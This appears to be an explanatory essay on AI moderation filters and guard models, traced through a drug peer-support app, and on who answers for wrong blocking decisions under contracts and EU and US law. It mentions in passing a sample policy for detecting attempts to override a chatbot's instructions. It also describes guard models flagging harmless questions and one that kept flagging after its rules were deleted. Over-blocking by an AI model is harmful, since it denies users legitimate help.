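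Palla and colleagues identify five challenges: turning policies into prompts, sensitivity to format, technological determinism, the changing roles of policy and machine-learning staff, and accountability. Technological determinism here means that people write rules a model can apply easily instead of the rules their users need. The paper compares this to the American television code of the 1950s and 1960s, which pushed local stations towards the same content. The advice to avoid "usually" carries some of this risk, because much good advice about drugs depends on circumstances. Sending those cases to a volunteer keeps human judgement in the process. Palla and colleagues also suggest a library of difficult real cases, which would show where a simple rule goes wrong.

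The change in roles matters even in a tiny organisation. An engineer who rewrites the dosing clause to make the model more consistent may also decide whether the chatbot can mention a waiting time, without realising that a drug worker should have made that choice.

### DoorDash's filter

The delivery company DoorDash had far more resources for this work. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how it built a filter for messages between couriers and customers. In the first version, a free moderation API with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A cheap language model cleared most of the rest, and about 0.2% reached a slower, more precise model that scored profanity, threats and sexual content from 0 to 5. The courier could cancel the order if a customer's message scored 4 or higher in at least two categories. That rule is DoorDash's own value judgement and is open to argument,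 since it would not cover a message that scored 5 for threats and 0 for everything else.

After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million data points from this system to train its own model, which now handles 99.8% of messages without help. If the training labels came from the earlier models, the new model probably still reflects their standards for what is unsafe.

DoorDash tested an outside service for two weeks by sending it every image without using the results. Staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones, found too many false positives and rejected the service. When the company began monitoring calls, people reviewed the flagged conversations until the categories and thresholds were reliable, and the system started ending calls automatically only after that. A small service could do the same at little expense by running a new policy for two weeks without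 blocking anything, while a volunteer reads the flagged messages and a few hundred others.

Pereira reports that low- and medium-severity incidents have fallen by 50% since the launch. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The figure also leaves out severe incidents and messages that the filter wrongly blocked. DoorDash has since turned SafeChat into a general moderation platform. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026), a conference talk, describes the platform's no-code workflows and backtesting, which means running a proposed rule on past messages to see which decisions would change.

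### IBM's tools for smaller teams

Software can take over some of this work. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents free tools from IBM that turn a policy into a structured form. For each risk, the policy writer lists what a model's reply may and may not contain, then chooses a type of response, such as an explicit refusal or a transfer to a human. In one example, a tourism app has two policies. Where adults can drink legally, the app refuses to help minors get beer, and where alcohol is banned, it steers every user towards other drinks. Another tool looks for cases where one policy allows what another forbids. The format also tracks versions, which IBM needed for an audit under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

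The tools can also generate test data. A language model writes prompts intended to break the policy, and IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, keeps only those it classifies as unsafe under that policy. This helps a developer who has few real violations. But the process discards harmless prompts that resemble violations, which the peer-support app would need to measure how often its filter wrongly flags messages. A developer who also uses Granite Guardian as the filter would overestimate how many violations it catches, because most of the violations it misses would never enter the test set.

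IBM tried the format on two small groups. In one trial, five specialists, including lawyers and AI scientists, revised ready-made policies for 102 risks, and a sixth person with authority in the organisation approved or rejected the results. The group cut the 102 to 80, mainly by merging duplicates and regrouping risks. In the other trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the form into Word to edit it. Both groups found the rules easy to work with but largely ignored fields such as response type.

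These trials also offer some evidence on whether people change policies that someone else wrote. The specialists changed a great deal, but IBM had asked them to and had given them colleagues to debate with. A developer with a deadline may just check that a template runs. It is hard to count how often developers edit policies, because those who download a policy and a guard model don't have to report their changes.

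### What the default policies contain

If the developer writes nothing, the vendor's default policy applies. *SingGuard* and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) present adaptable guard models from two Chinese companies, Ant Group and Alibaba, with quite different defaults. SingGuard has seven groups of harms, including politically sensitive content. YuFeng-XGuard has nine groups and 28 categories, which its makers took from the S-Eval benchmark because creating a new standard might have introduced biases. None of the 28 categories is named for politics, though one covers incitement to riots or illegal assemblies and another covers extremist ideologies.

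The table applies the two sets of definitions to messages on the peer-support app. These are readings of the text, not test results.

| Message | SingGuard's default | YuFeng-XGuard's default |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks whether a second pill is dangerous | Unclear: the default prompt covers content "involving" crimes, but the full taxonomy covers only planning or assistance | Could violate: "Drug Crimes" includes discussion related to drug abuse |
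| A user urges others to write to parliament about drug laws | Could violate: the default prompt lists "political advocacy" | Probably passes |
| The chatbot suggests a dose | Probably passes unless it counts as health misinformation | Could violate: the default covers unsafe or unqualified medical advice |

SingGuard's full taxonomy is narrower than its default prompt on politics too. It limits the advocacy category to attempts to fundamentally change or overthrow a political system, so a letter about drug laws should pass. But the taxonomy also covers insults to political leaders and "malicious caricature", which a satire site would presumably want to allow. Chinese restrictions on political speech may explain these categories. A developer outside China who kept the default would apply them to users who have no reason to expect them.

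The two models also handle a developer's policy differently. In SingGuard, it replaces the whole default, so a developer who supplies only a rule against selling drugs also removes the rule on suicide and self-harm, perhaps without noticing. YuFeng-XGuard lets developers add categories to the default and widen or narrow existing ones. This prevents such accidental removals, but the vendor's other rules stay in force until someone changes them.

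A default policy can still influence decisions after a developer replaces it. In its slow reasoning mode, SingGuard was right 91.6% of the time when content was safe under both the default and the supplied policy. Its accuracy fell to 72.2% when the supplied policy allowed something the default prohibited, and to 57.0% when the supplied policy prohibited something the default allowed.

### Templates, and whether it helps that developers can edit them

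Templates can return rule-setting to vendors. In ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, the organisation's chief technology officer praised gpt-oss-safeguard for its "bring your own policies and definitions of harm" design. Five months later, OpenAI released six ready-made policies for teenagers through ROOST's model community. Hosting companies also publish sample policies, such as the one in Groq's *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* for detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

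Some sample policies contain very little detail. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California, San Diego, gives the example of a rule against any request that "asks for credentials or secret keys". The rule is fine for demonstrating the code, but in a real campus chatbot it might block a student who asks to reset a forgotten password.

A developer can at least read and edit a borrowed policy. Someone who reads SingGuard's default prompt, for example, can find the words "political advocacy" and delete them. Organisations can also build on one another's work. The nonprofit everyone.ai, which advised on OpenAI's teen policies, went on to write a policy about young people relying too heavily on AI. A small service with good judgement and little time is probably better off editing a competent draft than writing a policy from scratch.

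Being able to edit a policy is much less useful without a way to test the result, so OpenAI provides a set of labelled examples for each teen policy and tells developers to run it before releasing any change. But the labels follow OpenAI's version of the rule. If a youth service edits the policy on age-restricted goods to permit something that OpenAI prohibits, the test will count verdicts that are correct under the edited policy as errors until the service relabels the examples.

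## Who answers for a wrong decision

Even a developer with a well-written, well-tested policy will wrongly block some messages. The person affected then needs someone who must explain the decision, justify the rule behind it and correct the error. Accountability is a duty to do these things, owed to someone who can demand it.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that the actor has an enforceable obligation to account for its conduct, and that the forum can question the actor, judge its answers and may be able to impose sanctions. The forum might be a regulator, an oversight committee, a journalist or the person harmed. A vendor that is free to ignore a complaint is not accountable in this sense, even if it chooses to answer.

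### The problem of many hands

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. One barrier to accountability was the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is to blame when it does harm. She also described companies that treat errors as inevitable "bugs", people who blame the computer, and vendors that own software without accepting liability for it.

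An error message such as "Our safety system could not process this request" blames the computer without saying who is responsible. The excuse that bugs are inevitable is more plausible for a classifier than for older software, since every statistical model makes some mistakes. But a company chooses roughly how many mistakes its classifier will make when it sets the threshold, and it should be able to defend that choice.

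Nissenbaum was writing mainly about software that one organisation assembled and sold. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that AI services have made the problem harder, because several companies now produce a result together while each controls its own part. They call the limit of what a company can see along the supply chain the "accountability horizon". A company usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that.

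A filter's vendor may not know that a customer runs a service for people who use drugs, and the developer who buys the filter can't see its training examples. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both the technology and its use to assess the risks reliably. The two companies also depend on each other unequally, since a small app may stop working without its vendor, which would lose little if the app left.

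Outsiders often can't see which organisations supply which others, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on these links as relatively underdeveloped. A regulator that finds a serious fault in one filter may therefore be unable to list the applications that use it.

### A complaint about the second pill

Suppose the user who asked about taking a second pill saw an error and wrote to the peer-support service the next day to ask why. The coordinator reads the question about the pill and agrees that the app is meant to answer it.

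If the app uses a fixed-category API, the log shows a drug score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.70. The coordinator can apologise and raise the threshold, but can't tell the user why a question asked in fear scored 0.80. The coordinator then writes to the vendor, whose support team may reply that the filter worked correctly because its category covers the whole subject of drugs. Both companies have followed their own rules, and the next person with a similar question may still see the error.

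If the app uses an adaptable guard model that writes out its reasoning, the log might show that the model treated the question as personal dosing advice. The coordinator can then edit the rule to say that it applies only to the chatbot, and run the message again. If the message passes, the service has corrected the rule in an afternoon. If the model still flags it, the cause may be the model's training, and only someone able to retrain the model can change that. The service could do this itself with downloaded weights, but few small organisations have the skill.

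| | Fixed-category API | Adaptable guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule? | The vendor | The developer, or the author of a template; the vendor's training still affects how the model reads it |
| Who set the threshold? | The developer, or the vendor if the developer kept the default | The developer, if the model returns a score; otherwise the vendor's training largely fixes how readily the model flags |
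| Who can explain the verdict? | The developer can give the category and score; only the vendor can investigate further | The developer can point to a clause and perhaps a reasoning trace, which may not show the real cause |
| Who can change it? | The developer can release the message or move the threshold; only the vendor can change the category | The developer can rewrite the policy; a model that ignores the new wording needs retraining |
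| Who must hear the appeal? | The developer, if a law or its own terms require it | The same |

With either kind of filter, the company that talks to the user often can't explain a decision because it doesn't know what produced it. The company that hears the complaint may also be unable to fix the fault. A vendor can fix a bad category, but it learns of the problem only if the developer passes the complaint on, and it can decline to act. If neither company has to listen to the user, the user has no guaranteed way to appeal.

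A system that depends on complaints will receive more complaints about messages wrongly blocked than about messages wrongly let through. Someone whose message disappears knows that something happened. But if a filter misses signs of self-harm on a companion app, or an offer of contaminated pills, no error message appears, and the person harmed may never learn that a filter was supposed to catch it.

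The adaptable guard model narrows the correction gap considerably, which helps developers who write their own policies. But it doesn't give the user anyone new to appeal to.

### What vendors' contracts assign

A contract could make wrong decisions easier to correct by requiring the vendor to investigate disputed ones. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement, the company's standard contract with business customers, has no such requirement. Under the agreement, customers are responsible for what end users do through their applications and "solely responsible" for judging whether outputs suit their use.

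OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This could help a developer with a plain error, such as the pregnancy question about a baby's kicks that its moderation service flagged as violence, although one wrong flag is unlikely to count as material. The promise doesn't help a developer who complains that a correctly applied category doesn't suit the application. Beyond that, OpenAI supplies the services "as is" and doesn't guarantee that they will meet a customer's requirements or that it will correct defects.

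The contract also determines who pays. If a third party, such as an end user, brings a claim against OpenAI related to a customer's application, the customer has to defend OpenAI and cover its costs, with no limit on the amount. In most other cases, each side's total liability is limited to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, so that limit would presumably be zero for a developer who buys nothing else. A developer who also spends $150 a month on a language model could recover at most $1,800.

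OpenAI must notify a customer when an update materially reduces what a service can do, but not of every change. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract with thirty days' notice. That is a short time for a volunteer-run service that would need to test a replacement. It is also unclear whether retraining a classifier counts as a material reduction. If the new model is better on average but flags more questions about drugs, OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not reduced what the service can do.

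The current version of OpenAI's agreement is dated 1 January 2026. It keeps the right to end the contract and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports the twelve-month limit, in an automated summary.

A related clause gives developers a reason to leave filters on. OpenAI promises in its *Service terms* (2026) to protect API customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filtering or safety features. Raising a drug filter's threshold should not affect this protection, since that filter has little to do with copyright. But a cautious lawyer who isn't sure which features are "relevant" may advise the developer to leave them all on.

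Customers can ask OpenAI once a year for an independent auditor's reports on security, but these don't cover whether the moderation service flags some groups more than others. Anthropic says it will periodically audit organisations that use its models to serve minors. In these examples, the model provider can examine the developer's safeguards, but the developer has no matching right to examine how a filter works.

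Other vendors make similar choices. Google Cloud, for example, says it is not responsible for how customers use its moderation scores. Vendors have a reasonable defence, because a company that offers a cheap or free classifier to thousands of customers can't check each use and would have to charge far more if it insured them all. The defence is weaker for things that only the vendor controls, such as the category definitions and the training data. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI service providers use contracts to keep control of their technology after customers deploy it, while disclaiming legal responsibility for the results.

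### EU law on platforms and AI

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives some users the right to an explanation and an appeal. Article 14 requires all online intermediaries to describe in their terms how they moderate content, including any automated decisions. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store material for their users. When a hosting service removes or restricts a post for breaking the law or the service's terms, it normally has to tell the user which rule the post broke, why, and whether automation played a part.

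Articles 20 and 21 place further duties on online platforms, which also spread users' posts to the public. Platforms must handle complaints free of charge, have qualified staff supervise the outcome instead of leaving it to automation alone, and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. Most organisations with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover of up to €10 million are exempt from both articles.

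If the peer-support app has a public forum, it would have to explain why it removed a post but, as a small organisation, might not have to hear an appeal. Conversations with its private chatbot don't reach the public, so the chatbot is probably not an online platform, and lawyers could disagree about whether it is a hosting service. The app may therefore not have to explain why the question about the second pill was blocked, or hear an appeal.

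The DSA places these duties on the service that restricts the post, even if it bought the filter from someone else. These articles do not require a vendor that only scores text for a customer to explain anything to the customer's users. But the law does affect the rules indirectly, because a forum that removes a post for breaking its terms has to identify the term. If its filter uses a vendor's broad drug category but its own terms ban only drug sales, it has no valid ground for removing a question about a drug's effects. The forum has to adopt the vendor's rule openly or stop enforcing it.

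Critics doubt that such procedures improve decisions. In Lawfare, a former Google lawyer argues that laws like the DSA are turning judgements about speech into a "compliance" function, similar to safety inspections at a factory. The peer-support service could send every user the same paragraph about its drug rule, which might satisfy an inspector without helping anyone understand the decision. Even so, users who receive that paragraph know which rule to dispute, unlike users who see only an error.

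The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Under the Act, a company that markets a system under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses one in its work is the deployer. The peer-support service might be both, because it offers a chatbot under its own name but runs it on another company's model. Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk uses, which it lists in fields such as employment, education and border control. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, although an app that used AI to triage patients in medical emergencies could be.

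Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. Such an agreement could narrow the explanation gap, but it would help the developer more directly than the user. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, and they have to seek it from the deployer. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses. The date matters little for the peer-support app if its filter is not high-risk.

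The Act also requires companies that make general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build on them, with exceptions for many open-source models. A vendor whose guard model only classifies text could argue that the model is too specialised to count as general-purpose. The duty that most clearly applies to the app is to tell people they are talking to an AI, which does not help them challenge a filter's decision.

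Before the AI Act was adopted, Cobbe and colleagues objected that a customer who used an AI service for an unintended purpose could become responsible for how another company had designed and trained it, while that company would face no obligations. The final text partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share information when a customer turns its system into a high-risk one. But the provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating that customers must not use the system this way, and a sentence in its terms may be enough.

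Data protection law has a similar problem. Cobbe and colleagues explain that customers of AI services are likely to be "controllers", who are mainly responsible for personal data, and that vendors usually claim to be "processors", who only follow instructions. Yet a small customer can hardly instruct a vendor whose system it can't inspect. EU courts look at who is actually in control, whatever the contract says, but someone first has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

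### The American position

No general federal law in the United States requires a company to give reasons for blocking a message or to hear an appeal. The main federal law on the subject, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, mostly protects companies. It shields online services that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable, and separately protects those who give others the technical means to do so. The second protection closely fits a company that sells a filter. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied it to a maker of security software whose product had blocked another company's program.

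An American user of the peer-support app would therefore have little chance of holding either company responsible for the blocked question, unless the service had promised an appeal in its terms. Congress made this choice because many companies would leave up more messages, including threats and abuse, if they could be sued over every message they removed.

States have begun to regulate the opposite error. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. This addresses the companion app with the lax policy more directly than anything in the DSA, because it sets a minimum that the developer can't remove. But the law applies to the operator, so if the protocol fails because a bought filter missed the warning signs, the operator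 has to answer for it and then try to recover the cost from a vendor whose contract limits liability.

### Detailed rules, loosely enforced

A law that requires published rules assumes that the filter applies them as written. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is less true when a language model enforces them. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A rule settles most questions in advance, while a standard leaves them to whoever applies it.

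Facebook's hate speech policy has become much more like a set of rules. It grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 300 in 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300. It now includes definitions, exceptions and examples of banned comparisons. Keydar and colleagues contend that a language model combines a vast number of patterns from its training, which they call "rules by the millions", instead of applying such a text clause by clause. The results can resemble a judge's use of discretion, but nobody can list the patterns or say how much each one counted.

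Researchers gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and three versions of an antisemitic claim about who owns the American media. Gemini labelled the claim hate speech when it had no attribution, not hate speech when it was attributed to the New York Times, and hate speech again when it was attributed to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The definition did not mention sources or quotations, so something other than the definition made Gemini's label depend on the source.

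Three sentences are too few to show how often this happens. The experiment also doesn't quite test the paper's main claim, because a one-sentence definition is closer to a standard than to a detailed rule. A policy with a clause on quotations might have produced more consistent results. But tests of guard models with longer policies support the same conclusion. The clearest case is DynaGuard, which kept flagging conversations after researchers had deleted the rules those conversations broke.

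Whoever applies a standard has more power than whoever applies a rule, which matters for accountability. If a guard model treats the peer-support policy as a standard, part of each decision comes from the vendor's training. A user can then read the service's published policy, see that it allows their question, and still not know why the app blocked it.

Keydar and colleagues also find that oversight bodies pay more attention to the wording of policies than to the systems that enforce them. In an early case before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, Facebook wanted the board to look at the outcome and claimed that it was irrelevant whether a machine had removed the post. The board can order Meta to restore a post, but its recommendations on other matters are not binding.

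### Whether a reasoning trace counts as an explanation

Keydar and colleagues argue that a guard model that writes out its reasons gives only the impression of explainability, and their own experiment provides a good example. Gemini labelled a bare claim about media ownership as hate speech, but not the version that named the New York Times. Its explanation for the second label was that the sentence made a claim about media ownership but did not express hatred, which was equally true of the bare claim. The only difference between the two was the newspaper's name, which the explanation did not mention.

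A developer can test the reason given in a guard model's trace by changing the part of the message it refers to and running the message again. Suppose the trace lists the user's asking about taking more as the reason for flagging the question about the second pill. The developer could cut the message to "Took a pill an hour ago and barely feel it". If the model now passes it, the stated reason probably mattered. If the model still flags it, the reason was at best incomplete, and the developer should not repeat it to the user.

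Even an accurate trace covers only part of what the user is owed. It may show that the model treated the question as a request for dosing advice, but someone at the peer-support service must still justify the rule against such advice or commit to changing it. A trace is therefore useful evidence for the person who answers the complaint, as a score or a log entry would be, but a service that simply forwards it to the user has not explained its decision.

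### Proposed remedies

The cheapest remedy is for vendors to publish each category's definition, with its exceptions and a few borderline examples. Developers can then spot a bad fit before they buy, and users can see which rule to dispute. Where a vendor promises that its service will match its documentation, as OpenAI does, a precise definition also gives the developer a standard to hold the vendor to. The usual objection is that people who want to evade a filter will read the definition too. A vendor could keep a list of coded drug terms private for that reason, but the objection hardly applies to stating whether a drug category covers requests for safety information. The more serious weakness is that the classifier may not follow the definition, as Perspective's users could have discovered.

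Vendors could also share a log of changes, like the one a developer might keep for its own policy. This would help most with services that vendors now retrain without notice. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal by Cobbe and others called reviewability, in which organisations record "contextually appropriate information" throughout automated decision-making, including the human choices made before the model ran. For the peer-support app, this could mean recording who chose the threshold of 0.70 and why.

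Keeping records is risky on an app where people describe illegal drug use, because a stored message could harm the person who wrote it if the police or a hacker obtained it. The service could keep the verdict, score and version numbers but delete the text, and ask a user who complains to send the message again. But it could not then review the blocked messages of people who never complained. The service would have to weigh that loss against its users' privacy, and it could reasonably ask them which they prefer.

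Auditors could check for problems that do not show up in a definition or a log, such as whether a filter flags one group's harmless messages more often than another's. Keydar and colleagues recommend regular mandatory audits by expert public bodies, with published results. Audits are also one of the few remedies that can detect harm a filter misses, because an auditor can send it known violations without waiting for a victim to complain. Researchers have already tested filters this way from outside, but they could not inspect the training data to find the causes of the errors.

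Vendors may object that audits would expose trade secrets, an obstacle Keydar and colleagues acknowledge. A confidential audit with a public summary would address much of this objection, and vendors already accept a similar arrangement for security. It is harder to establish whether a filter suits a particular application, because auditing the vendor alone isn't enough. The auditor would also need to study the developer's purpose, threshold and typical messages, and few small developers could afford to pay for that. An audit also measures error rates across many messages, so a user could rarely learn from it why a particular question was blocked.

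Shared liability would oblige companies to put mistakes right, whereas definitions, logs and audits only produce information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes "accountability fragmentation" along AI supply chains and proposes allocating responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. By these criteria, the developer in the blocked-question case should answer for most of the harm if it kept a drug category that the vendor had clearly documented as covering the whole subject. If the developer wrote a clear exception and the vendor's guard model failed to apply it, the vendor should bear more of the responsibility, provided it had advertised the model as able to follow such exceptions.

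A user would struggle to prove any of this, because the two companies hold the evidence. The law could let the user claim from either company and leave the two to divide the cost, which would also give each a reason to keep good records. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, notes that the problem of many hands has prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. Contracts could undo either reform. A vendor that had to pay a user could recover the money from the developer under a clause like OpenAI's, so a law on shared liability would need to limit such clauses, at least for faults that only the vendor could have prevented.

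Liability would also change how companies set their filters. A vendor that had to pay for every missed overdose but not for blocked questions would lower its thresholds, and the peer-support app's users would see more errors. A vendor might also withdraw a free service to avoid the risk, leaving small developers with no filter. Both dangers are serious reasons against liability for every wrong verdict.

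A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law, or a customer with enough bargaining power, could require vendors to investigate disputed decisions that developers send them, reply within a fixed time, and either correct the fault or explain why not. Developers would have to give their users a person to complain to. The cost would grow with the number of complaints, so vendors of free services might need to limit investigations to serious or repeated errors. The user who asked about the second pill would still deal only with the peer-support service, but the vendor would have to respond when the service disputed a decision.
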